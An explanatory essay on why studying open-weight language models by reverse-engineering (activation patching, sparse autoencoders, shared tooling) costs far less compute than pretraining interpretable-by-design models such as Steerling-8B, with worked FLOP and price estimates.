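# Why reverse-engineering open-weight models is cheap and interpretable pretraining is expensive

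## Two ways to an understandable model, and the argument about their costs

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained system arrives at its outputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are hard to explain because developers design the training process, but the network learns its own procedure for turning a question into an answer. Researchers can take a finished model and work out what it does, which is called reverse-engineering, or they can train an interpretable-by-design model, whose parts people can understand from the start. Researchers can start reverse-engineering with a model they download, but designing an interpretable one usually requires a training run, which costs more. It is harder to establish whether this difference in cost also explains how researchers have divided their effort between the two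 approaches.

### Weights, activations and pretraining

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores for tokens more likely to come next. It represents each input token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Inside a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the list at each position separately. The individual units of the MLP are called neurons.

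The weights, or parameters, are the numbers by which a layer multiplies its input, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate results, and they change with every input. For example, a novel and a tax form pass through the same weights but produce different activations.

Pretraining sets the model's weights, which start out random. The model reads a very large corpus of text and predicts each next token. An algorithm measures the error in the prediction (the loss), works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model can write fluent text. Later stages turn it into an assistant, but pretraining is usually the most expensive stage.

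Some developers publish their models' trained weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it, and record or alter any of its activations. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the classic example, and Alibaba's Qwen models are a more recent one. Outsiders who use a closed model see only the text it returns. This severely limits interpretability research, because most of its experiments involve changing an activation partway through the computation.

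### One behaviour traced, one model constrained

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. It describes reverse-engineering as three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

In the programming language Python, a string of text may open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same one. To find out how a model predicts the closing mark, for example, a researcher can give it two snippets of code that differ only in the opening mark, record the activations on each, and copy selected activations from one run into the other. If the predicted closing mark flips, those activations carry information about which mark opened the string. Repeating the test narrows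 the search to a circuit, a small set of model parts and connections that carries out the behaviour.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how a model chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. The earliest MLP turns the opening mark into two signals. The first is positive for either kind of mark, which records that a string has opened. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. The model still did the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed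 only the circuit. Interpreting a circuit by hand took them roughly one researcher-day.

That model was a weight-sparse transformer, which the team had trained with nearly all its weights at zero so that its circuits would be small. In ordinary dense models, circuits for such tasks were about 16 times larger at a comparable loss. To study a dense four-layer model, the team trained a sparse companion model together with linear maps that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the companion's quote-type signal from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. So the dense model seems to store the type of mark in a form that it uses, though the experiment did not show its full circuit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, came closer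 to tracing how an ordinary model does such a task. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces, looked for the few pieces that matter on a given input, and traced how the model closes a bracket.

In the design approach, the researcher chooses the concepts before training instead of looking for them afterwards. A concept bottleneck places a list of named concepts between the model's input and output. One part of the network maps the input x to a list of concept activations, c = φ(x), and another computes the prediction from these alone, y = ψ(c). Training minimises two losses together, one for wrong predictions and one for concept activations that disagree with labels supplied in advance. If ψ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept activations, so a reader can see how much each concept contributes. In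 an invented example, the next token "verdict" might score 2.2, the sum of 2.1 from "law", 0.4 from "news reporting" and −0.3 from "cooking". Setting "law" to zero would reduce the score to 0.1.

No list of named features covers everything in a text, so later designs add a channel of unnamed features for the rest. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck of this general kind into Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' eight-billion-parameter language model.

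Explanations from the two approaches can fail in different ways. Madsen and colleagues object that reverse-engineering applies its tools to a model that wasn't trained to be explained, so a classifier may show that some information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. In a linear bottleneck, the contributions add up exactly by construction, but this doesn't guarantee that the feature labelled "law" responds only to law. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to specify every relevant concept in advance. They also stress that even when a model is built to be easy to decompose, someone still has to interpret the parts and check the interpretation. The design approach therefore removes only some of the labour of reverse-engineering.

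Designing for interpretability is the older approach. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three threads in the history of the field. Much early work used small or medium-sized models that people could read more or less directly, such as decision trees and linear models, and this work continues in concept bottlenecks and related architectures. As large neural networks spread in the 2010s, a second thread tried to explain why a model had made one particular decision. It produced attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score each part of an input by its influence on the output. The third thread, mechanistic interpretability, followed models that generalised more broadly, such as the image network Inception and the language model GPT-3, and studies how a network solves a whole class of problems. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced a circuit in the smallest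 version of GPT-2 for choosing the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. In the days of decision trees, fitting a new model cost almost nothing, so budgets had little to do with the choice between explaining a model and redesigning it, but large-scale pretraining made cost an important part of that choice.

### Two rules for counting computation

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Two rules of thumb go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a model with N parameters:

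- running it costs about 2N FLOP per token;
- training it costs about 6N FLOP per token.

The 2 comes from matrix multiplication, which uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds a backward pass that takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth-observation data, gives the breakdown for a single layer: 2 FLOP per parameter to compute the output, 2 to pass the error signal back to the layer's input, and 2 to work out how the weights should change. An interpretability method that needs error signals but doesn't change the weights therefore takes about 4 FLOP per parameter.

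Both rules are approximations. Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, from N. They also omit the part of attention that takes more compute as the text gets longer. By their formulas for a standard transformer, this omitted compute is n/(12d) times the 2N estimate, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the length of the list that represents each token. With d = 4,096, it is about 2% of the estimate at 1,024 tokens. At about 49,000 tokens it equals the estimate, so the 2N rule gives only half the true figure.

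Running a model of one billion parameters on a million tokens to study its activations takes 2 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 300,000 times as much. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, and the remaining factor of 100,000 comes from the amount of text. Gao and colleagues cite a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. At that speed, the study would take about two seconds and the pretraining about a week, though real programs reach only part of the peak.

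A week on one processor is affordable, so the expense of pretraining depends on the scale at which researchers must show that a new architecture works. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much computation. That is nearly two years on the same processor at peak speed, or about 17,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour).

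### The argument in four steps

The argument that cost has shaped the field runs as follows.

1. Work on released models is cheap to enter.
2. Showing that an interpretable-by-design model is competitive requires costly pretraining.
3. Researchers go where entry is cheap.
4. So cost, more than expected payoff, explains why most effort goes to reverse-engineering.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about cost, so they can be checked against compute counts, hardware prices and records of training runs. On a first look, this evidence favours both. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares what several methods need before circuit analysis can start. The paper's own method, which factorises the weights of an existing model, needs little or no data. Methods that train an auxiliary network or a decomposition need text to train it on, and training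 a sparse model from scratch needs a full pretraining corpus. Yan, Huang and colleagues have a method to promote, and their comparison covers the inputs to an analysis, not the cost of a finished explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the design approach, adds that built-in constraints often complicate optimisation and raise the cost of training.

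Steps 3 and 4 are claims about causes, so counting FLOP cannot establish them. The relevant evidence is what reasons researchers give for their choices, whether they switch methods when prices fall, and what they work on when they have plenty of compute. If well-funded laboratories also preferred reverse-engineering, a shortage of compute could not be their reason. Step 4 also depends on most effort going to reverse-engineering, which has to be checked by counting.

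Step 4 also does not follow from the other three. Reverse-engineering can be both cheaper to start and more promising, so its low cost may not be why researchers choose it. Hardly any of the models that people actually use are interpretable by design, and someone who wants to understand those models has to study them, whatever the alternatives cost. There are also technical reasons to doubt how well the design approach works. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train for understandable activations produced models that did not perform competitively, and that single neurons still ended up representing several concepts. A researcher might avoid the approach for that reason, however much compute they had. To establish step 4, a defender of the argument has to show that cost outweighed such considerations.

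### Three meanings of cost

The argument is also easy to overstate, because "cost" can mean at least three things.

The cost of entry, the subject of step 1, is what a newcomer must spend before getting a first publishable result. The demonstration cost, the subject of step 2, is what someone must spend to show that an architecture is competitive, even if it is exactly as efficient as the standard one. The efficiency penalty is the compute an architecture needs to reach some level of capability, divided by the compute a standard model needs to reach it.

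An interpretable architecture can have a low compute penalty and still be expensive to work on, or the reverse. Let k be the penalty and C the training compute of the standard model that a new architecture has to match. A successful demonstration then takes at least k × C of compute, not counting failed runs and comparison models. Even with no penalty (k = 1), that is a full pretraining run. But a researcher on a small budget can study an architecture with an enormous penalty by training a very small version and publishing what it shows. Estimates of k vary widely. Gao and colleagues put it at 100 to 1,000 for their weight-sparse models, while Madsen and colleagues report only a small, fixed offset for concept-based models, a result that Guide Labs obtained on its own product.

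Steps 1 and 2 therefore compare the cost of a first paper with the cost of a convincing success. It would be fairer to compare a first paper on a released model with a first paper on a tiny interpretable one. For more ambitious work, the fair comparison is between a full explanation of a large existing model and a competitive interpretable model. Gao and colleagues consider such an explanation prohibitively expensive for a frontier model with their method.

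The efficiency penalty causes a further difficulty for step 4, because it makes the result less useful as well as making the research more expensive. In Gao and colleagues' models, the penalty applies to running as well as training, so it would affect every later user. Few developers would deploy a model that costs a hundred times as much to run as an equally capable rival. A researcher may avoid such an architecture because the experiments are too expensive or because they expect nobody to use the result, and a high value of k is equally good evidence for both explanations.

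## What an experiment on an open-weight model costs

A researcher who experiments on an open-weight model pays only the marginal cost, which is the cost of running one more experiment on a model that already exists. Most experiments don't change the weights, so they take roughly the compute needed to run the model, which is 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Pretraining is a fixed cost that the developer has already paid, and it doesn't grow with the number of people who study the model.

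A student who downloads the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B does not have to repeat the computation used to train it. Meta reports training the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the 6N rule comes to 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Who pays for the models

The models that appear most often in interpretability papers come from a handful of developers, who released them for different reasons. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, at first holding back the larger versions because it feared misuse. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, is still common in tutorials and first experiments. Two non-profits, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, want outsiders to study their models. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which range in size, on the same data in the same order and published snapshots from throughout training so that researchers could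 see how the models develop. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models along with the weights.

Commercial developers have other motives for releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that Meta could give Llama away because it doesn't make its money by selling access to models, and that it would benefit from outside developers' improvements. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its free Qwen models can bring in customers who need somewhere to run them. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of its Gemini models.

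Interpretability is at most a secondary reason for these companies to publish weights, so the low price of the research depends on business decisions that the researchers don't control. The low price isn't specific to reverse-engineering, since outsiders could run an interpretable-by-design model of the same size for about the same price per token if a company released one. Companies mostly subsidize research on standard transformers because those are the models they train for other purposes.

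### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another, as in the earlier experiment on closing quotation marks. Its cost is easy to estimate because it consists of little more than running the model many times.

The example in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability techniques for non-experts, uses two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher wants to know which parts of the model carry the information that separates the two cases. A sweep over the attention heads, along the lines that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend, goes like this:

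1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt (the target) unchanged and record the scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved from the source.
4. Measure how far the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head.

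A common measure for step 4 starts from D, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The effect of a head is then

effect = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target).

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch alone turns the target's answer fully into the source's. In a made-up example, D is 6 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and patching one head raises the Colosseum value to −1. The effect is 3/10, so this head accounts for 30% of the difference between the prompts.

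The sweep's findings depend on the choice of prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a head that tracks only the language or the kind of question has the same output on each, and swapping it does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda show how other pairs isolate other information. Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates where the model stores the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve. So each new question needs its own pair of prompts and its own sweep.

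The direction of copying also matters. Suppose component C gives the right answer only when A and B both send it the right signal. Copying A's activation from a successful run into a failing one changes nothing, because B's signal is still wrong, so the researcher misses A. Copying either A's or B's activation from the failing run into the successful one breaks the answer, so the researcher finds both. If either signal is enough for C, the researcher finds both components by copying into the failing run and misses both by copying into the successful one. A researcher who doesn't yet know how the circuit fits together has to sweep in both directions.

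Some models also contain backup heads, which partly compensate when an experimenter disables another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, making the disabled head appear only about 30% as important as it was.

These complications require more sweeps and more judgement. A careful study of one behaviour might use ten sweeps, one in each direction for five pairs of prompts, so the cost of a single sweep matters.

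### The arithmetic of a sweep

For a set of 1,000 prompt pairs with 20 tokens per prompt, one pass over either the source or the target prompts processes 20,000 tokens. A sweep needs one pass over the source prompts, one over the unchanged targets and one more for each attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 (32 layers of 32).

The times below are for one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre processor with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. They are based on an assumed utilisation of 40% of that peak.

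| | GPT-2 small | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 20,000 tokens | 5.0 × 10¹² FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Passes in the sweep | 146 | 1,026 |
| Whole sweep | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Time on one A100 at 40% utilisation | about 6 seconds | about 44 minutes |

The larger model is 65 times the size of the smaller one, but its sweep takes about 450 times as much computation because it also has seven times as many heads to test. A better program could reduce the computation for both models. Patching a head in layer 20 doesn't change layers 1 to 19, so the program can save their results and start from layer 20. Doing the same for every head avoids about half the work of the whole sweep.

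Madsen and colleagues trained the interpretable Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion. By the 6N rule, this takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.35 × 10¹² ≈ 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 200,000 times as much as the sweep on a model of the same size, mostly because the sweep processes only about 20 million tokens. At the speed assumed in the table, a single A100 would need more than 16 years for the training run.

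A whole project takes more than one sweep. The training run uses 20,000 times as much computation as ten sweeps, and even a thousand sweeps, counting failures and repeats, would use only about 0.5% of the training run's computation. The gap remains large for any reasonable guess about how many experiments a paper needs, although the comparison is between a modest result and a finished model.

The 40% assumption is less reliable. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed activation patching with four software libraries on a machine with four H100 processors, which are faster than the A100. A batch of 32 prompts took about 0.34 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, and the libraries differed by only a few hundredths of a second. At that rate, 1,000 prompts take about 10.5 seconds and a sweep of 1,024 heads takes about three hours.

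Small batches of short prompts make poor use of a fast processor, which may explain part of the gap. A sweep may also take less time than the timing suggests. If each timed run included both the source pass and the patched pass, a program that saved the source activations once would need less time per head. Three hours is the safer figure for planning, though a well-tuned program might take 44 minutes.

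*Environment Setup*, an online tutorial for interpretability beginners, puts the price of renting an A100 or H100 at roughly $1 to $2 an hour. Prices vary by provider and over time, but at those rates three hours on one processor cost between $3 and $6. If the experiment used all four processors in the machine, it would cost under $25.

Finer detail takes more compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer's MLP, or about 459,000 in all. Patching them one at a time on the same prompts would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or two weeks on the A100. For large models, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches and using fast approximations such as attribution patching.

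Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with calculus. One backward pass gives the gradient g of the output measure D with respect to each activation in the target run, which is how much D would change per unit of change in that activation. The method then estimates the result of a patch as

change in D ≈ g × (a_source − a_target),

where the two a's are the activation's values in the source and target runs. The source pass takes 2N FLOP per token, and the target pass with its gradients takes 4N. For the 8-billion-parameter model this comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than ten seconds at the assumed speed, and it covers every head and neuron at once. The estimate treats the model as if it were linear near the target's activations, so it can go badly wrong when a patch makes a large change. Researchers can use it to draw up a shortlist and then patch the shortlisted components properly.

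### Memory and the size of model people study

FLOP counts leave out memory, which often determines what hardware a researcher needs. The model's weights must fit in the processor's memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, but the free processor on Google Colab, a service for running code in a web browser, has 15, according to *Environment Setup*. GPT-2 small fits easily, since it needs about half a gigabyte even at four bytes per parameter.

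Saved activations also take up space. The heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B together output 4,096 numbers per token, so saving them for all 32 layers and 20,000 tokens takes about 5 gigabytes. A researcher can avoid this by working in batches, which makes the program slightly more complicated.

The largest models are hard to experiment on because they need so much memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters manageable for laboratories with high-end processors. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory just to run, so the researcher must split it across many processors in several machines and adapt the experiment to the split. Even if the weights are free, this requires a cluster and somebody who can operate it.

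Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for the effect of this barrier in 184 interpretability papers. They recorded the largest open-weight model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better ones were available for download. They conclude that engineering and infrastructure may be holding researchers back. But small models are also easier to understand, so researchers might start with them even if they had unlimited hardware. The survey stops in 2024, and small models have become much more capable since then. Still, papers about "open-weight models" were often about weak ones, so the few dollars in the worked example shouldn't be taken as the cost of studying the best models available.

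### Tools that others have written

To copy an activation, researchers have to access it during the computation, because normal model code discards intermediate results. PyTorch, the software framework behind most open-weight models, lets users attach hooks, small functions that run at a chosen point in the computation and can read or change the numbers there. But developers organise and name the parts of their models differently, so a hook written for one model may not work on another.

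TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda created and volunteers helped to develop, gives different models a common interface. One command loads a model, and another runs it on a prompt and returns the output with a cache, a labelled store of the activations. The input to the first layer has the same label in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Users can also pass in their own functions to edit, remove or replace activations while the model runs. They can therefore write the five steps of the patching sweep as a short loop and reuse it on another model with few changes.

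Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that version 3.0 of the library, released on 17 April 2026, supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0. Because many models share an architecture, this covers 9,000 models. The TransformerLens documentation now lists more than 50 architecture families. These figures don't measure how many people use the library or for which models.

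NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, helps researchers study models that are too large for their own hardware. A user writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch code. NNsight first turns the code into an intervention graph, which describes which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. The user can then run the graph locally or, by adding one setting to the code, send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). This service keeps large models loaded on a shared cluster and inserts each user's graph into a run of the model.

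Sharing one loaded copy of a model among many people saves money, and it saves time because nobody has to wait for the weights to load. In tests, sending a request over the network added a roughly constant delay, so for models of 3 billion parameters or more, the remote service was faster than loading and running the model on a dedicated machine. The service ran a pilot with Llama-3.1-405B, whose 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would alone fill the memory of more than ten 80-gigabyte processors.

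The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, and a supercomputing centre provides most of its hardware, so public money covers part of the marginal cost at this scale too. Users can only study the models that NDIF hosts, and closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude are not available.

Other tools let researchers use what somebody else has already trained. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and training one for a large model can be expensive. Researchers can use the SAELens library to train these autoencoders or load published ones. When TransformerLens dropped its own support for them, Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* directed users to SAELens. On the Neuronpedia website, people can look up a feature and see the passages of text that activate it most strongly. In 2025, Anthropic released an open-source circuit-tracing library,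 which draws a graph of how features influence one another and the final output on a given prompt. A newcomer can use all three tools without training anything.

### Why a new architecture starts without these tools

An architecture that nobody else uses lacks most of this support at release. Until version 3.0, TransformerLens had a single transformer implementation, and contributors had to fit every supported model into it. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, adding an architecture meant rewriting its forward pass inside the library. Any difference between the copy and the original could introduce a bug, which a researcher might mistake for a discovery about the model. The project's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, described the extra reimplementation and checking as a problem. Larson writes that support for new models fell behind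 the field while requests for them piled up.

Version 3.0 wraps the developer's original code. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that maps parts of the code to the library's standard components, such as embedding, attention and MLP. An automated test then checks that the wrapped model gives the same outputs as the original. Larson was also working on a tool that would have Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft the adapters.

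Adapters are much less work than reimplementation, but they require the new model to have parts that resemble the standard ones. Mamba, for example, uses a running internal state instead of attention. Larson calls the first version of support for Mamba and similar hybrid designs rough and in need of further work. The problem is smaller in NNsight, which accepts any PyTorch network, but it has no standard component names for these models either, so the researcher has to know the model's code.

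The closer an interpretable-by-design model is to a standard transformer, the more existing interpretability tooling it can use. A weight-sparse transformer still has the usual attention heads and MLPs, so existing hooks for those parts still work. Steerling-8B places its concept module between a fairly conventional stack of layers and the final step that scores the vocabulary, so an adapter could treat the stack in the usual way and add an entry for the module. A design without layers or attention would need more new code.

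Trained tools are harder to replace than software. A sparse autoencoder learns the activations of one layer in one model, and its dictionary is useless for another model, even one with an identical architecture. The feature pages on Neuronpedia are also specific to one model. A new dense model starts without these tools too, but if it is popular, someone may train autoencoders for it. That is less likely for an experimental architecture with few users.

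This disadvantage shouldn't count fully against the design approach, though, because an interpretable model may not need all the missing tools. A researcher who can read each concept's contribution from a linear bottleneck doesn't need a sparse autoencoder to find those concepts. They would still want patching to check whether a concept's activation has the effect expected from its label, but a few hand-written hooks may be enough for that.

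### Short cycles

Short experiments also save researchers time. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda named the speed of his experiments as one of the attractions of the field. A fast experiment lets a researcher form a guess, test it and revise it several times in an afternoon. The sweep on GPT-2 small takes about six seconds, and thinking about the result takes far longer, so a faster computer would hardly speed up the work.

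A sweep of 1,000 prompts on the 8-billion-parameter model takes three hours, which is long enough to interrupt the work. A researcher can explore with 50 prompts instead, which takes about nine minutes, and save the full set for the final check. Shrinking a pretraining run is riskier, because an architecture that works well in a small model may do worse in a large one.

Mistakes also waste less time when the model is already trained. If a researcher lines up the prompts wrongly or patches the wrong layer, strange results appear within minutes. An error in the loss function or training data of a new architecture may not show until the model has trained for days. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of containing a mistake that shows only in the final result. Getting a sound result then takes two attempts on average. The second attempt adds six seconds to the GPT-2 sweep, but it adds a week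 at the processor's peak speed to the billion-parameter pretraining run in the earlier example. Teams that train models watch the loss during the run and stop when something looks wrong, so the real gap is narrower than this calculation suggests.

Running experiments quickly can weaken the evidence. A sweep over 1,024 heads is 1,024 tests, so a few heads may show an effect on a small set of prompts by chance. A researcher who can try many prompts and behaviours may also be tempted to report the neatest result. In the AXRP interview, Nanda agreed that it was fair to criticise the field for picking tidy examples, such as simple algorithms in very small models. To guard against these problems, researchers need to use new prompts, test in both directions and try to prove the explanation wrong. These checks need little computation but take up much of the researcher's time.

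### What a newcomer needs

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and has mentored many people entering the field, told newcomers in September 2025 that they could learn mechanistic interpretability on their own. He said it required only modest compute and had short feedback loops. He suggested at most a month of full-time study, or about 200 hours, then two to four weeks of small projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommended research sprints of one or two weeks, changing topic after each unless the project was going well.

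He said a beginner could start on Google Colab but would soon find it too limiting and should learn to rent a GPU in the cloud. A recent MacBook Pro or a computer with a powerful gaming graphics card might also run some models. He recommended TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion parameters and NNsight for larger ones, including Llama-3.1-405B on the shared service. He suggested practising the basic techniques on GPT-2 small, and thought a newcomer should be able to use a sparse autoencoder but didn't need to know how to train one.

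For research, Nanda's default choice was Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which came in a good range of sizes. He also considered Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 decent options for work on models without a built-in reasoning mode. Newer models have come out since, but his reason for preferring dense models still applies. The alternative, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through only a fraction of its parameters. This reduces the compute needed per token, but all the parameters still have to sit in memory, so a researcher needs more or larger processors. Several of the most capable open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, have this design, so the 2N rule can make them look more accessible than they are.

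Nanda created TransformerLens, recruits people into the field, and openly describes his view of it as biased. But the calculations above support his claim about compute. A beginner who rented a processor for 200 hours at $1 to $2 an hour would spend $200 to $400, enough for dozens of three-hour sweeps on an 8-billion-parameter model. His timetable is harder to check because it rests on his experience as a mentor, and people who do well in a competitive mentoring programme may learn faster than most.

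If his timetable is roughly right, a newcomer needs two or three months. Even at a modest salary, that time costs far more than renting the processor.

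## Where reverse-engineering becomes expensive

A newcomer can find where a model stores one piece of information by patching attention heads. But each patching sweep starts from a question the researcher already has, so sweeps don't produce a full list of what the model's activations represent. Examining individual neurons doesn't produce one either, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Their main tool against it is the sparse autoencoder, which can take far more compute to train than any sweep requires.

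### Fitting a dictionary to a model's activations

To train a sparse autoencoder and its dictionary of features, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and save the activations at one point, such as the output of layer 12.
2. Shuffle them, so that each batch mixes tokens from many documents.
3. Pass each activation x through an encoder, which gives every feature in the dictionary a strength. The list of strengths, f, is mostly zeros.
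4. Pass f through a decoder, which adds up the active features in proportion to their strengths. The sum, x̂, is an approximate copy of x.
5. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss, and continue with the next batch.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use the loss

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the copy. ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets how much each one adds to the loss. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of features per token and copy x almost perfectly, but nobody could read the result. A high λ gives short lists of features but poor copies. Teams usually train several versions with different values, which multiplies the cost. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, but they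 still have to choose k.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation, which makes it more useful for tracing circuits.

If x has n numbers and the dictionary has M features, the encoder and decoder have about 2nM weights in total, so by the 6N rule training takes about 12nM FLOP per token. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, n is 2,304. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest dictionaries for this model, with 16,384 features, on 4 billion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. Collecting the activations takes more than ten times as much compute, because the 2.6-billion-parameter model has to process all 4 billion tokens, although one pass can supply activations from every layer. The largest dictionaries have about a million features and 4.8 billion weights,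 more than the model itself. Training each of these took 16 billion tokens and 256 times as much compute as training one of the smallest.

Larger dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the number of features in the dictionary. Compute per token grows in proportion to M, so total compute grows roughly as M^1.65. A dictionary ten times larger therefore takes about 45 times the compute. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he heads, had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If the GPT-4 trend held, a dictionary of a billion features would take more than 300 times the compute of one with 30 million. The billion is a guess, and the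 trend has to break somewhere because each feature would eventually receive almost no training data.

Larger models take more compute to reverse-engineer. They have wider activations and more layers, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that they also need a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error. Some of that compute can be wasted on features that stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, this happened to up to 90% of the features in the researchers' autoencoders, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder when they used countermeasures.

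### What the large efforts cost

That autoencoder has 16 million features. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from one layer of GPT-4, but has not disclosed how wide those activations are. If they were 12,288 numbers wide, like GPT-3's, the formula would give about 9 × 10²² FLOP, more than was used to pretrain Steerling-8B. Software that skips inactive features could reduce this to about a sixth. When the team replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's copies, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

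Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from the same year, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three points per layer, and a few layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues reported that it took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so by the 6N rule Gemma Scope took at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. Google DeepMind (2024) also reported that it took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, close to the first estimate.

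The estimate for pretraining Steerling-8B is also 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, so Google DeepMind used about as much compute on dictionaries for models it already had as Guide Labs used to pretrain an interpretable one. This comparison makes the design approach look somewhat better than it should, because Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 autoencoders, many of them variants of one another. Training one dictionary of 131,072 features on the output of each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3% of Gemma Scope's total.

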